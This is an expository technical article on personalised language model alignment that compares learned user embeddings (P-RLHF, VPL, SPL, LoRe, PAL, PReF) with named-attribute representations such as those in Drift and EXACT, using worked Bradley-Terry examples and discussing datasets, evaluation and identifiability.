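# Named attributes versus learned embeddings for representing a user's preferences in language model alignment

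## Pairwise feedback and the ways to represent a user

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. To make it a useful assistant, developers then adjust it to human preferences, which is called alignment here. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. This produces one model that behaves the same way with everybody. Personalised alignment aims at a model that adapts to each person, so the system must store something about that person. It can store a list of named attributes, such as "concise" or "formal", with a number for how much the person likes each. It can also store an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learns from the person's choices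 and whose entries have no given meaning. A person can read and correct the list. The embedding isn't limited to a fixed list of words, but experiments are needed to show whether that makes it more accurate.

### Two users and one pair

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask an assistant how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and both see the same two responses. Response A is two plain sentences about freezing the wax and scraping it off. Response B is three friendly paragraphs that also explain why a warm iron works and wish the reader luck. Ana picks A and Ben picks B. Pairwise feedback is a record of such choices, showing which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Conflicts like this one are ordinary. *Personalized Soups* (2023) gives the example of some people wanting concise and unpretentious responses while others want informative and polite ones.

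A reward model scores responses, and the score is meant to be higher for responses people prefer more. A standard reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the user. Suppose Ana prefers response A and Ben prefers response B to the same prompt. The model can score A higher, which is wrong for Ben, score B higher, which is wrong for Ana, or score them equally, which predicts neither choice. More data will not help, because the model's input is the same for both users.

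The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns rewards into predicted choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If Ana's reward is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that she picks A about 69% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, since the formula uses only the difference.

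*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the model scores A 0.8 higher than B, the penalty is 0.37 when the person chose A and 1.17 when they chose B. If developers pool feedback from nine people like Ana and one like Ben, the average penalty is smallest at a difference of about 2.2, which predicts A with 90% probability and so describes the group correctly but Ben badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves an impossibility result for this set-up and describes how a model aligned with a single reward moves towards the majority's preferences and does not reflect the minority's.

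Pooling users' choices can misrepresent even the group as a whole. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry users. For example, suppose half the users prefer response A to response B 90% of the time and are indifferent between B and response C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C 90% of the time. Every user then prefers A to C 90% of the time. Across the population, A beats B in 70% of choices, and B beats C in 70%. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches those two figures predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, instead of the true 90%.

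### From a reward to a model, and back

A reward model only scores responses. To get a language model that writes high-scoring ones, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities stray from those of the base model. The penalty keeps the new model in the region where the reward model's scores are reliable. Rafailov and colleagues build on the known exact solution to this problem:

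$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. If A and B were the only possible responses and the base model produced A with probability 0.2, Ana's reward difference of 0.8 with $\beta = 0.5$ would multiply the odds of A by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. The probability of A would rise from 0.20 to 0.55, and a smaller $\beta$ would raise it further.

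For real text $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses in a pair. This leaves the log-ratio reward, which is the log-probability of a response under a modified model minus its log-probability under the base model. In the example, the log-ratio reward is 1.02 for A and −0.58 for B. The difference is 1.60, and multiplying it by $\beta = 0.5$ gives the 0.8 from the start.

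Rafailov and colleagues modify the model by training it. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies the same formula to a model that differs from the base model only by extra words in the prompt. If the extra word is "concise", the log-ratio reward measures how much more probable a response becomes when the prompt asks for concision, without any training. Several systems score responses on named attributes this way. Every modified model is optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratio, so the algebra holds whatever words one adds, but it does not guarantee that the resulting number tracks what a person means by "concise".

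### Three forms of user representation

The conflict between Ana and Ben goes away if the reward depends on the person as well as on the prompt and the response. This extra input is the user representation, which is whatever a system stores about a person to predict or serve their preferences. The examples below represent Ana in each of the three main forms.

| Form | What the system stores about Ana |
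| --- | --- |
| Named attributes | concise +0.8, direct +0.5, humorous −0.3 |
| User embedding | (0.42, −1.31, 0.07, 0.88) |
| Written profile | "Ana wants the answer in the first sentence and no small talk. On medical questions she accepts more length." |

An attribute is a named property of a response that a person can read and judge. Designers usually fix the list of attributes, called the attribute vocabulary, before they see any feedback. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form in which each user has an attribute weight between −1 and 1 for every attribute, each response has an attribute score for every attribute, and the user's overall judgement is the sum of the products. Suppose response A scores 0.9 on concise, 0.7 on direct and 0 on humorous, and response B scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With the weights in the table, A totals 1.07 and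 B totals 0.05, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a 73% chance that Ana picks A. A reader can see that this prediction comes mostly from concision. Some systems drop the weights and keep only a short selection of attributes. EXACT, for instance, by default stores three attributes from a vocabulary of 42 for each prompt that a user has already judged.

A user embedding is also a list of numbers, but training sets them together with a function, shared by all users, that predicts each user's choices from them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists low-rank reward models, reward factorisation and latent-variable methods among recent work that represents users by a few hidden dimensions. Ana could not tell from a value of −1.31 in her embedding whether the system has misunderstood her.

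A written profile describes the user's preferences in ordinary prose. It can hold conditions, like the one about medical questions, that a row of weights cannot express. However, a language model has to interpret the profile each time and may apply it where it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines a user whose stored profile mentions a lively home and small reunions, and who asks for something to buy for a moody cat. It argues that any retrieved preference influences the model's output, even one unrelated to the question.

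Guan and colleagues also list methods that store a user's preferences in the weights of the language model itself, often as an add-on module with under 1% of the model's parameters. Like an embedding, these weights are hard for a reader to interpret, and there are many more of them.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

"Implicit" has two meanings in the literature. An implicit preference is one that the user has not stated and the system must infer from behaviour. An implicit representation is one that nobody can read. A system can infer unstated preferences and still store them in a readable form. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit user preferences" in its title to mean unstated ones, but its method stores each user as weights on named attributes. One real user, user1280, had said they used language models only for learning a language. The responses this user chose scored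 higher than the rejected ones by 1.46 on "concise", and lower by 1.19 on "old-fashioned" and 1.09 on "proverb". The system inferred these preferences from the user's choices, and anybody can read them. When Yu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for their "implicit, less interpretable preference representations", they mean representations that nobody can read, and they describe Drift's weights as explicit.

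Whether to infer a user's preferences is a separate question from how to store them, though the case for inference is sometimes taken as a case for embeddings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for inference, but it doesn't bear on the storage format. Kirk and colleagues asked people how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them, and later asked which of these had decided their choice of a response. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, though they warn that the conversations, the models or the task design may account for part of the gap.

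### The two datasets

Much of the evidence on named attributes comes from two collections of human judgements, and both differ somewhat from what their use in this field implies.

For PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey and talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Many of the 8,011 conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to rate each of up to four responses in the first turn, and two responses from the winning model in every later turn. Researchers derive pairs from these ratings, though EXACT describes the participants as picking one of two responses. Kim and colleagues put the average at 19.5 examples per user, which is very little data for learning a person's taste. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that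 length would not sway the ratings. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means PRISM contains little evidence about who likes long answers, and "concise" is usually the first attribute people think of.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released the other dataset with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Some labellers judged many pairs, which is useful for studying individuals. But these were hired workers, and Stiennon and colleagues trained them to apply the researchers' criteria, chiefly how faithfully a summary conveys the post. The training worked, in that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Because the dataset was designed to reduce personal differences, it is poorly suited to studying them. The remaining differences between labellers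 are partly taste and partly error, and the choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

### Pairwise accuracy and win rate

Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which a method picks the response the user preferred. The measure's great strength is that the right answer comes from the user. Guessing gives 50%, but this is a low bar because people's preferences overlap a good deal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports above-chance accuracy even for reward models that see no profile of the user. The best model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% in every domain. A fair test therefore compares a user representation with a good model that knows nothing about the user.

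Small samples are another problem. Yu and colleagues draw ten PRISM users with about 20 pairs each and hold back a fifth for testing, leaving about four test pairs per user, or 40 in all. On 40 pairs, a method with a true accuracy of 65% can score anywhere from 50% to 80% by chance. They repeat the draw three times, but even the combined total of about 120 test pairs leaves a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way.

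Accuracy also measures only how well a reward model ranks existing responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) concludes that accuracy is a very poor guide to which reward model will personalise well in systems that use a reward to steer each word choice as they write.

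Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge decides that a method's new response suits the user better than a rival's, usually the unmodified model's. The user is almost never available to judge, so a language model does it instead. In EXACT, the judge is Gemini-3-Flash, which is given the user's earlier choices and then picks between the two new responses. Its choice is therefore a guess at the user's taste, based on much the same records that the method under test uses.

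Such judges also reward responses that only appear personalised. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalisation scored the result 1.78 on a ten-point scale, against 0.81 for an ordinary response. To correct for this, they simulate users and randomly assign the styles each kind of user likes or dislikes. A judge's bias towards a style then helps as often as it hurts, and a model that ignores the user has an expected win rate of exactly 50%. Judges' scores also depend on the order in which answers are shown. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) had a judge score answers in both display orders, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72.

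*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), by contrast, collected 419 judgements from nine people and found that its language model judge agreed with the human majority in 90% of cases. The nine were computer science graduate students who read somebody else's profile. The result therefore supports using a language model in place of an outside reader, but it does not measure how often the person in the profile would have agreed. Kim and colleagues point out that to measure this, researchers would have to go back to the same users with the new responses.

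## User embeddings learned from choices

Methods for learning a user embedding differ most in how they handle a new user. Some systems have no vector for that person until they retrain, some compute one from a few choices, and others fit a few weights over reward functions already learned from other people.

### A vector for each known user

The most direct method is a table with one row per user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call their version P-RLHF. The row for user $i$ is

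$$e_i = e_0 + o_i,$$

where $e_0$ is common to everybody and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. The system puts $e_i$ in front of the prompt, where the vectors for extra words would go, so it works like a prefix that nobody could type. In two of the three experiments the prefix is as long as ten words.

Training adjusts the table and the language model together. Write $s_i(x,y)$ for the log-ratio reward of a response when the model has user $i$'s prefix, and $s_0(x,y)$ for the same quantity with the common prefix $e_0$. The loss for one recorded pair is

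$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta[s_i(x,y_w)-s_i(x,y_l)]\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\beta[s_0(x,y_w)-s_0(x,y_l)]\big).$$

The first term fits Ana's vector to Ana's choices. The second fits $e_0$ to everyone's choices, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A new user gets $e_0$, which leans towards the majority. They can add a written description of themselves, but their choices have no effect until developers train a row for them.

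To check that the vectors work, Li and colleagues replaced the judgements of the ten most active labellers in the Reddit summaries dataset with simulated ones. Seven of the simulated labellers always preferred the longer summary, and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues had predicted the empty summaries, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a user who always picks the shorter text has an infinite reward difference in its favour, and the shortest text is an empty one. Although empty summaries are useless, the vectors had clearly captured the preference.

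In their second test, Li and colleagues used six simulated users, each with one fixed preference about expertise, informativeness or style. GPT-4 made the choices and later judged the results. P-RLHF won 91% of comparisons against a model trained on the same choices without data on which user made them. It also won 70% against a model that had the user's true preference in its prompt, which they treat as the ideal. But that model had no preference training, so some of the 70% may come from the training rather than the vectors.

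On PRISM, which contains real people's choices, the system used both a stored vector for each user and what the user had written about themselves. It won between 62% and 66% of 76 comparisons against a model that also learned from the choices but had only the written information. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. A version with the vector but no written information won 51% on the same 76 samples and 65% on a larger set of 256 turns from 70 users.

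### An encoder that computes the vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which replaces the table with an encoder, a network that takes a few of a person's choices and outputs the vector. A new user answers two to eight questions, and the system needs no further training.

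A handful of choices leaves a lot of doubt about somebody's taste, so the encoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single vector. For a user with recorded choices $D$, it gives a normal distribution $q(z \mid D)$ with a mean $\mu$ and a variance for each entry. The system draws a vector $z$ from it, and a reward model $r(x,y,z)$ scores responses with $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

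$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first part of the training objective rewards correct predictions. The second is a penalty, with weight $\gamma$, on how far the user's distribution departs from the prior, a standard normal distribution used to represent a user before any choices are observed. The penalty keeps the encoder from memorising individual users. It also keeps the vectors in one region, so a new user's vector will probably be close to those the reward model was trained on.

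Poddar and colleagues also use the spread of the distribution to choose questions, picking those whose answers should reduce the uncertainty about $z$ the most. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions, but they did not test it on language.

For the language experiments, the researchers simulated users with UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One user always picks the more helpful response and the other picks the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two agree. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, an ordinary reward model reached a pairwise accuracy of 49.8% and VPL reached 74.8%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. An ordinary reward model can do little better than chance on pairs chosen for disagreement, so the 25-point gap in the two-user test shows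 that the encoder can tell the two kinds of user apart. The benefit should be smaller on everyday feedback, where people often agree.

### Posterior collapse

VPL can also fail without any visible sign. The penalty is zero when the encoder gives every user the standard normal distribution, whatever they chose. The vector is then pure noise, so the reward model does best by learning to ignore it and scoring responses the same way for every user. This is called posterior collapse, after the posterior, the distribution that the encoder computes from a user's choices.

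*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this failure in VPL and suggests two causes. The first is that choices are noisy and the text behind them is complicated, so early in training the vector carries little that the reward model can use. The second is that the reward model sees the full prompt and response, and can predict many choices from those alone. Once the reward model stops relying on the vector, making the vector informative no longer improves predictions, and the penalty pushes the encoder's output back to the prior. Kim and Kim confirmed the collapse by replacing the user's vector with random noise, which hardly changed the reward model's predictions.

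Their remedy starts from an imaginary opposite of each user, who makes the reverse choice on every pair. In runs that had not collapsed, they noticed that the opposite's mean vector was roughly the user's own with the signs reversed, while the variances stayed the same. In collapsed runs the user and the opposite got identical outputs. Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) therefore adds a term that pushes the encoder towards the mirror image:

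$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the vector of log-variances, $\eta$ is a weight, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first part is 0 if a user has $\mu=(0.8,-0.3)$ and the opposite has $(-0.8,0.3)$, and 1 if both have $(0.8,-0.3)$. Two changes to the model support this. The first allows the distribution to be non-normal while keeping information that reverses under a swap separate from information that does not. The second increases the vector's influence on the reward when its signal is strong.

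Kim and Kim tested SPL on users built from UltraFeedback, with two or four kinds of user. They count an entry of the vector as active if its mean varies noticeably across the test data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one setting of the penalty:

| Method | Accuracy, two kinds | Active entries, two kinds | Accuracy, four kinds | Active entries, four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
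| Ordinary reward model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight tested, while SPL gained about five points. The results with two kinds are harder to explain, because VPL's entries were active but it did no better than a reward model given no information about the user. An entry can vary from person to person without helping to predict anything, so checking for collapse cannot replace comparing the method with an ordinary reward model.

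These figures don't refute the original VPL result, because the two tests must have used different pairs. A model without user information can't average above 50% on pairs where two equally common users always disagree, but the ordinary model here reached 62.6%.

### Weights over shared reward functions

An encoder must learn to turn any set of choices into a vector. A simpler option is to assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common ones. The system learns the common tastes from everybody's choices, and then only has to learn a short list of weights for each user.

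The idea comes from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each response, and the user's reward in every cell. Feedback covers very few of the cells. If every row is a mixture of the same $B$ rows, the system can learn those from all users together and has only $B$ numbers to find for each person. With language the table would need a column for every possible text. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore replace the columns with a function $R(x,y)$ that computes $B$ rewards for any prompt and response. In its simplest form this is one trained layer on top of an existing reward model. User $i$'s reward is

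$$r_i(x,y)=w_i^\top R(x,y),\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \textstyle\sum_k w_{ik}=1.$$

For a new user, the system keeps $R$ fixed and finds the weights that best predict a few of the user's choices. Bose and colleagues report better prediction than earlier methods on several preference datasets, including for people not in the training data. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a user's reward difference for a pair always lies between the smallest and the largest of the $B$ differences. If one function rewards long answers, a user who dislikes them therefore needs another function that rewards short ones.

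PAL gives the mixture a geometric form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place each user at an ideal point $a_i$, and a response is better the closer it lies to that point. With a minus sign so that higher is better, the reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=-\big\|f(x,y)-f(a_i)\big\|^2,\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

All users share the map $f$ and the $K$ prototype points $p_k$, and the weights are again positive and add up to one. Suppose, leaving $f$ aside, that the prototypes are $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ and that Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Her ideal point is $(2,0)$. A response at $(1,0)$ scores −1 and one at $(6,0)$ scores −16. A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt and replaces the distance with a dot product:

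$$r_i(x,y)=\Big\langle f(y),\ \sum_{k}w_{ik}\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle.$$

Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their own formula.

Chen and colleagues compared PAL with P-RLHF on the Reddit summaries, using simulated users who differ only in whether they prefer long or short summaries. For known users, PAL-B reached 92.8% and P-RLHF 91.1%. For new users, PAL-B reached 91.6% and P-RLHF about 55%. The gap is large because PAL used ten choices from each new user, while P-RLHF gave them the common vector and scored the same as a model with no user vectors. The result shows that ten choices help a great deal when users differ in a single respect, but not that prototypes use those choices better than other methods would.

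Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, drop the restriction on the weights. In their method, PReF, the reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=\lambda_i^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where the $J$ entries of $\phi$ are shared reward functions and the entries of $\lambda_i$ can be any numbers, including negative ones. Fitting $\lambda$ and $\phi$ together is unstable, because the best value of each depends on the other. PReF therefore first factorises the table of observed choices for a reasonable starting point, and then refines both with a penalty on large user vectors.

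PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. For a pair of responses, let $d=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference in features. The answers so far give the matrix

$$H=\sum_s \sigma'(\lambda^\top d_s)\,d_s d_s^\top+\beta I,$$

where $\lambda$ is the current estimate, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. $H$ is large in directions that the questions have already explored. The next question should be one with a large $d^\top H^{-1}d$, because its answer is the hardest to predict from what the system knows. Suppose a user has answered four questions with $d=(2,0)$, twice each way, so that the estimate is still zero and the slope is 1/4. With $\beta=1$, the diagonal of $H$ is 5 and 1. Another question with $d=(2,0)$ scores 0.8, while one with $d=(0,2)$ scores 4. PReF then generates two responses that differ in the chosen direction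 and asks the user to pick.

With simulated users, PReF needed five answers to outperform a standard reward model, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that determining a user's weights takes 10 to 20. They also tested the method on real people, which few papers in this area do, and PReF's responses won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default ones. This result doesn't show whether the responses suited each person or had a style that most people would prefer to the default. Giving users responses written for someone else's weights would test that.

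Work in 2026 has concentrated on the first few questions, when the system knows least about the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) applies VPL's treatment of uncertainty to shared reward functions. It infers a user's preferences from one set of their pairs and computes the personalised reward on another. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* starts with no data and learns from one user after another. Its method, CODuel, models earlier users' vectors as a mixture of several groups and starts each new user from that mixture instead of from zero. In the main test, a tutor chose two of six teaching styles for each question, and a simulated student picked the better answer. Compared with choosing the two styles at random, CODuel reduced the gap between the answers shown and the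 best available answers by 44% to 48%. This was a little over half the reduction possible if each student's best fixed weights were known in advance.

### How different the users must be

All these methods learn the shared functions from other people's choices, and if those people are too alike, their choices leave part of the functions undetermined. Suppose there are two features and every user's vector is a multiple of $(1,2)$. Adding $(2,-1)$ to a response's features doesn't change any user's reward, since $1\times 2+2\times(-1)=0$. No amount of feedback from these users will therefore show whether a response has features $(3,1)$ or $(5,0)$, but a newcomer with the vector $(1,1)$ would give the first a reward of 4 and the second 5.

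*Personalized Alignment Revisited* turns this into a condition on the users. Their vectors must together span every direction of the reward in which an error could change the best response to some prompt. Errors in other directions do no harm. The condition is met if the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users has full rank, which means that the users' vectors span the whole space. Full rank requires at least as many users as the vectors have entries, and users with the same taste count only once toward that number.

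The theory measures regret, the reward a user loses because the system's top choice isn't the best response for them. If the diversity condition holds, a simple system that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has total regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. These results assume a fixed, finite set of users and a clear winner for every prompt, so they don't directly cover new users. The claim that diversity is also necessary when learning from a fixed dataset is less secure, because the theorem that gives the fast rate there doesn't assume diversity. The supporting experiments are simulations with artificial rewards and no language model.

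### Why the entries have no fixed meaning

Even when the feedback determines every user's reward exactly, it doesn't determine the numbers in the vectors. Take the reward $r_i=\lambda_i^\top\phi$ and any invertible matrix $M$. Replace the features $\phi$ with $\phi'=M\phi$ and every user vector $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i'=(M^{-1})^\top\lambda_i$. Then

$$\lambda_i'^{\,\top}\phi'=\lambda_i^\top M^{-1}M\phi=\lambda_i^\top\phi.$$

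Both versions give the same rewards and predict the same choices, so no amount of pairwise feedback can distinguish them. Shenfeld and colleagues note that their own method has this property.

As an example, let $M$ add the second feature to the first:

| | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's vector | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Ben's vector | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
| Features of response A | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
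| Features of response B | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Ana's rewards for A and B | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| Ben's rewards for A and B | 10 and 12 | 10 and 12 |

Both versions predict that Ana picks A 73% of the time and that Ben picks B 88% of the time. In the first version, Ana seems to care twice as much about the second feature as about the first, while in the second she seems to care about both equally. Ben likes the second feature in one version and dislikes it in the other. The cosine similarity between their vectors is 0.71 in the first version and 0.20 in the second, so grouping users by how close their embeddings are depends partly on which version training happens to produce.

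The entries of a VPL embedding are no better defined, even though VPL's reward model isn't a dot product. We can reverse the sign of any entry, along with the signs of the weights that multiply it in the reward model's first layer, without changing any prediction. The penalty also stays the same, because the standard normal distribution is symmetric. An entry of −1.31 in Ana's embedding could just as well have been +1.31. The argument is less exact for P-RLHF, where the same network also processes ordinary words, but nothing in its loss gives an entry a meaning.

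### Constraints that would fix the entries

PReF's penalty on large user vectors limits their scale but still allows rotations, which don't change lengths. A quarter turn changes Ana's vector from $(1,2)$ to $(-2,1)$ and the features of response A from $(3,1)$ to $(-1,3)$, but the reward is still 5. To rule out rotations, one can require the feature differences to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and the entries of the user vectors to be uncorrelated with unequal variances. Ordering the entries by variance then leaves only their signs free.

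LoRe and PAL require positive weights, which narrows the possible sets of reward functions but doesn't by itself determine a unique one. Suppose Ana's weights over two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are $(0.4,0.6)$ and Ben's are $(0.6,0.4)$. We can define new functions $0.6R_1+0.4R_2$ and $0.4R_1+0.6R_2$. Ana's weights become $(0,1)$ and Ben's $(1,0)$, with the same rewards as before, so two users who seemed to have mixed tastes now each appear to follow a single reward function. The reward functions are unique up to their order if they are linearly independent and each has at least one user who puts all their weight on it. But researchers would have to assume that such users exist, since the choices cannot confirm it.

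Another option is to choose $J$ reference people whose tastes are independent and fix their vectors at $(1,0,\dots,0)$, $(0,1,\dots,0)$ and so on. Everybody else's entries are then the weights that combine the reference people's rewards into their own. These weights are informative only to somebody who knows what the reference people like. The entries are unique but still unnamed, and some methods try to name them after training by looking at which responses get more reward when an entry is larger.

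Fixing the features before training avoids the problem. CODuel does this in its tutoring test, where six features indicate which teaching style an answer uses and a seventh is a model's rating of how well that style suits the question. A student's weight for the worked-examples style therefore measures how much they like worked examples compared with the other styles. The weight is only relative because adding the same amount to all six style weights would not change any predicted choice.

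## Named attributes and how a response is scored on them

Systems built on named attributes fix their features in advance, as CODuel does with its teaching styles, but their features describe responses in general. Their designers have to choose the attributes and then find a way to measure each one, such as how formal a response is.

### An option as a sum of its attributes

The approach comes from decision analysis, which developed methods in the 1960s for choosing between options that differ in several respects at once. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, gives the example of a weapon system, which a buyer might judge by performance, cost and delivery date. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, describes each option as a row of numbers, one for its score on each attribute. The simplest version values an option $y$ with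 the same weighted sum that gave Ana's totals for responses A and B:

$$V(y)=\sum_a w_a\, s_a(y).$$

Suppose one job pays 4,000 a month with 30 days of holiday and another pays 4,500 with 20 days. Somebody who values each day of holiday at 60 a month gets totals of 5,800 and 5,700 and takes the first job. Somebody who values each day at 40 gets totals of 5,200 and 5,300 and takes the second. Each job's scores for pay and holiday are the same for everybody, and only the weight given to holiday differs between people.

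Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describe how decision makers can work out such trade-offs by systematically probing their own feelings. With language models, the system usually has to infer the weights from pairwise feedback instead. The scores are also harder to get, because the formality of a paragraph isn't a known number like a salary.

### A vocabulary of 42 words

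The attribute vocabulary that Kim and colleagues wrote for Drift, and that Yu and colleagues reuse in EXACT, has 42 entries. Yu and colleagues divide it loosely into style, tone, expertise and values, with a few examples of each. Here is the whole list under those four headings, with one entry left over:

| Group | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Style | Formal, Concise, Vivid, Easy, Vague, Creative, Storyteller, Old-fashioned, Internet Slang, Proverb, Exclamatory |
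| Tone | Direct, Modest, Respect, Critical, Persuasive, Emotion, Empathetic, Humor, Energy, Pessimistic, Sycophant |
| Expertise and reasoning | Analytic, Engineer, Code, Social, Realist, Myopic |
| Values and outlook | Principled, Flexible, Spontaneous, Hedonist, Utilitarian, Meritocratic, Collectivist, Individualistic, Western, Eastern, Eco-friendly, Tech Industry Priority, Conspiracy |
| None | Base |

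Drift includes attributes that few people would want in an assistant, such as "Sycophant" and "Conspiracy". They make more sense given that a weight can be negative, so the system can record that a user dislikes flattery. Kim and colleagues also suggest checking how strongly each attribute is active for a user, so that a developer can block harmful ones before the system writes anything.

In Drift, "Base" labels the plain instruction "You are an AI assistant", the baseline that the system compares the other 41 instructions against, so it isn't an attribute. EXACT treats it like any other attribute. For one user on one prompt, EXACT selected "Concise", "Emotion" and "Base" as the best description of what the user wanted, although "Base" has no meaning that a reader could check.

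### What the weighted sum takes for granted

A weighted sum of named attributes describes a person's preferences correctly only if the list contains everything that matters to them. Suppose a pharmacist always picks the response with the correct dose. Two responses that differ only in the dose will get nearly the same score on every attribute in the table, so the predicted probability of choosing either one is close to 50%. If correct responses also tend to sound more analytic, the pharmacist's choices will produce a positive weight on "Analytic". The profile will look plausible, but the system will write analytic-sounding responses that may be no more accurate.

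The gap matters for the Reddit summaries because the 42 words Yu and colleagues list include none for faithfulness, the labellers' main criterion. However, two of their three example prompts for summaries show "Faithful" as a selected attribute.

Asking users to write their own list would not solve the problem, because people forget things that matter to them. Decision researchers have found that when people see a longer list, they rate the objectives they left out about as important as the ones they thought of. A designer can add attributes, but each one requires estimating another weight, and a typical PRISM user supplies only about 20 examples. Accuracy is hard to score even as a named attribute, because the scoring model can only favour claims that match what it has already learned.

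Kim and colleagues tested the five attributes of HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Although this list includes correctness, weights on it predicted users' choices less well than weights on the researchers' own vocabulary, even when they cut that vocabulary to five attributes. But the researchers' five came from a pool of about 40, while HelpSteer2's five were the same for everyone, and the two lists were scored by different methods. The result supports having a wide choice of attributes, but it doesn't show that users care little about correctness.

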